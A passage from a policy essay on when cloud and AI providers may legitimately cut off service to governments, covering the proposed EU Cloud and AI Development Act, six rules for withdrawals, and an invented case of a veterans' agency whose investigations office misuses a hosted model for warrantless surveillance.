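The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, calls the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory and predicts a fragmented market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Open Future, a research group that favours public digital infrastructure, concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo. Each is right about a different part of the market, since level 3 would exclude American companies from some contracts and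 level 1 would leave them most of the rest.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the act as legislation in progress on 18 November. If the EU adopts it in late 2027, as planned, governments would have until late 2028 to finish their first risk assessments and perhaps until late 2029 to move.

### When a withdrawal is legitimate

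A government with good safeguards can survive a cutoff, but that doesn't settle when a provider ought to make one. The disputes so far suggest six rules:

1. The provider publishes its limits in advance and applies them to every customer. Ukraine planned an attack across a Starlink boundary that nobody had told it about.
2. It has evidence of a breach and keeps a record of it.
3. It tells the customer what it has found and gives it time to answer or to move.
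4. It uses the narrowest measure that would stop the abuse.
5. It keeps running any service that people's lives depend on.
6. Somebody independent of both sides can review the decision quickly.

Microsoft came fairly close to following these rules in Israel, except that no outside body reviewed its decision. The speed limit on Ukraine's drones in October 2026 fell much further short of them, since Ukraine received neither notice nor reasons.

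People who oppose giving companies a veto over governments would still object that the company writes the limits, but the customer would have a way to overturn a bad decision. Even a company with commercial or political motives would need evidence of a breach, and it could cut off only what the breach involved.

A provider can't follow its own rules when it is obeying its home state, so the state needs rules too. Christakis proposes an agreement among democracies whose rules would include protection for essential services and a right to challenge a suspension. He wants it open to democracies in the OECD and G20 and to any other willing country. A deal between only Europe and America would have left out India in the Nayara case.

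The EU and the United States set a partial precedent in 2019, when they began negotiating how each side's investigators could obtain electronic evidence held in the other's territory. Christakis thinks this shows how governments can reconcile conflicting orders. But the talks had stalled by 2025, and their subject was easier than cutoffs because police on both sides wanted access to the evidence. A state that controls the providers would give up power by agreeing to limit cutoffs, and would get little back unless it also feared being cut off. The EU's own use of sanctions gives Washington a small reason to fear that.

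### A surveillance office and forty hospitals

An invented case shows where the six rules conflict. A national veterans' agency runs 40 hospitals and an investigations office, which all share one account for a hosted AI model. The hospitals send 200,000 requests a day, mostly to summarise patient records and check prescriptions, and the office sends 500. A newspaper publishes documents showing that the office is using the model to match phone locations to the names of 3,000 protesters, 100 people a day, without the warrants that national law requires. The provider's published policy forbids this.

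The first rule is met, but the provider still needs evidence, because the newspaper's documents might be forged or incomplete. To check them, the provider would have to read the office's requests. If the whole agency uses one access key, the provider can't find those requests without looking through patients' records. Encrypting stored files with the agency's own keys protects patients from a foreign government, but it also hides the surveillance, because the provider can't read those files at all.

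Notice causes a worse conflict. With 30 days' notice, the office could identify

100 × 30 = 3,000 people

which is everyone on its list. It could also copy the results and move to another supplier, as Unit 8200 reportedly did with its recordings within days of a newspaper article. If the agency were in the EU, it could even ask the provider to help under the Data Act. But if the provider acts without notice and the newspaper is wrong, it has stopped a lawful investigation on the strength of a news story.

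The way the agency's account is set up also determines how narrowly the provider can cut off service. If the office has its own key, the provider can block that key without affecting the hospitals. If everyone shares one key, the provider would have to filter requests by their content. A filter that stopped 95% of the office's requests and wrongly stopped 0.1% of the hospitals' would block 475 surveillance requests and 200 medical ones a day, and some of the medical requests might be warnings about a dangerous prescription.

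Even with separate keys, the office's staff could use a hospital's key. Their 500 requests would add only 0.25% to the hospitals' traffic, too little to distinguish from an ordinary busy day. The provider's promise never to interrupt the hospitals could therefore let the office keep using the service undetected.

The best compromise is to treat the office's service and the hospitals' service differently. The provider would save its access logs, block the office's key immediately, and give its reasons the same day. A reviewer named in the contract would then decide within five days whether to restore access. The hospitals would keep their service throughout and get full notice of any later change. If the newspaper was right, the block will have prevented up to 500 people from being identified during the review. If it was wrong, the office will have lost five days, which could be serious if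 it was following a dangerous suspect under a warrant the newspaper had missed. Even this compromise would not be allowed under the usual disputes clause in American federal contracts, which requires the provider to keep working.

Choosing the reviewer is difficult too. A local judge has the best claim to interpret local law, but may not be independent of the government. A judge in the provider's home country may be independent, but would give foreigners the final say over a national agency. An arbitration panel that both sides choose when they sign the contract avoids some of these problems, though a government that intends to break the law is unlikely to agree to one.

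Separate accounts for hospitals and investigators would cost the agency very little and remove most of the danger to patients. The agency should arrange them when it buys the service, because neither side is likely to do so calmly during a dispute. But if the agency has also kept a second supplier ready, as a careful buyer would, the office that was cut off can resume its work there within days. The first provider would no longer be involved, and only a court or parliament with authority over the agency could stop the work.
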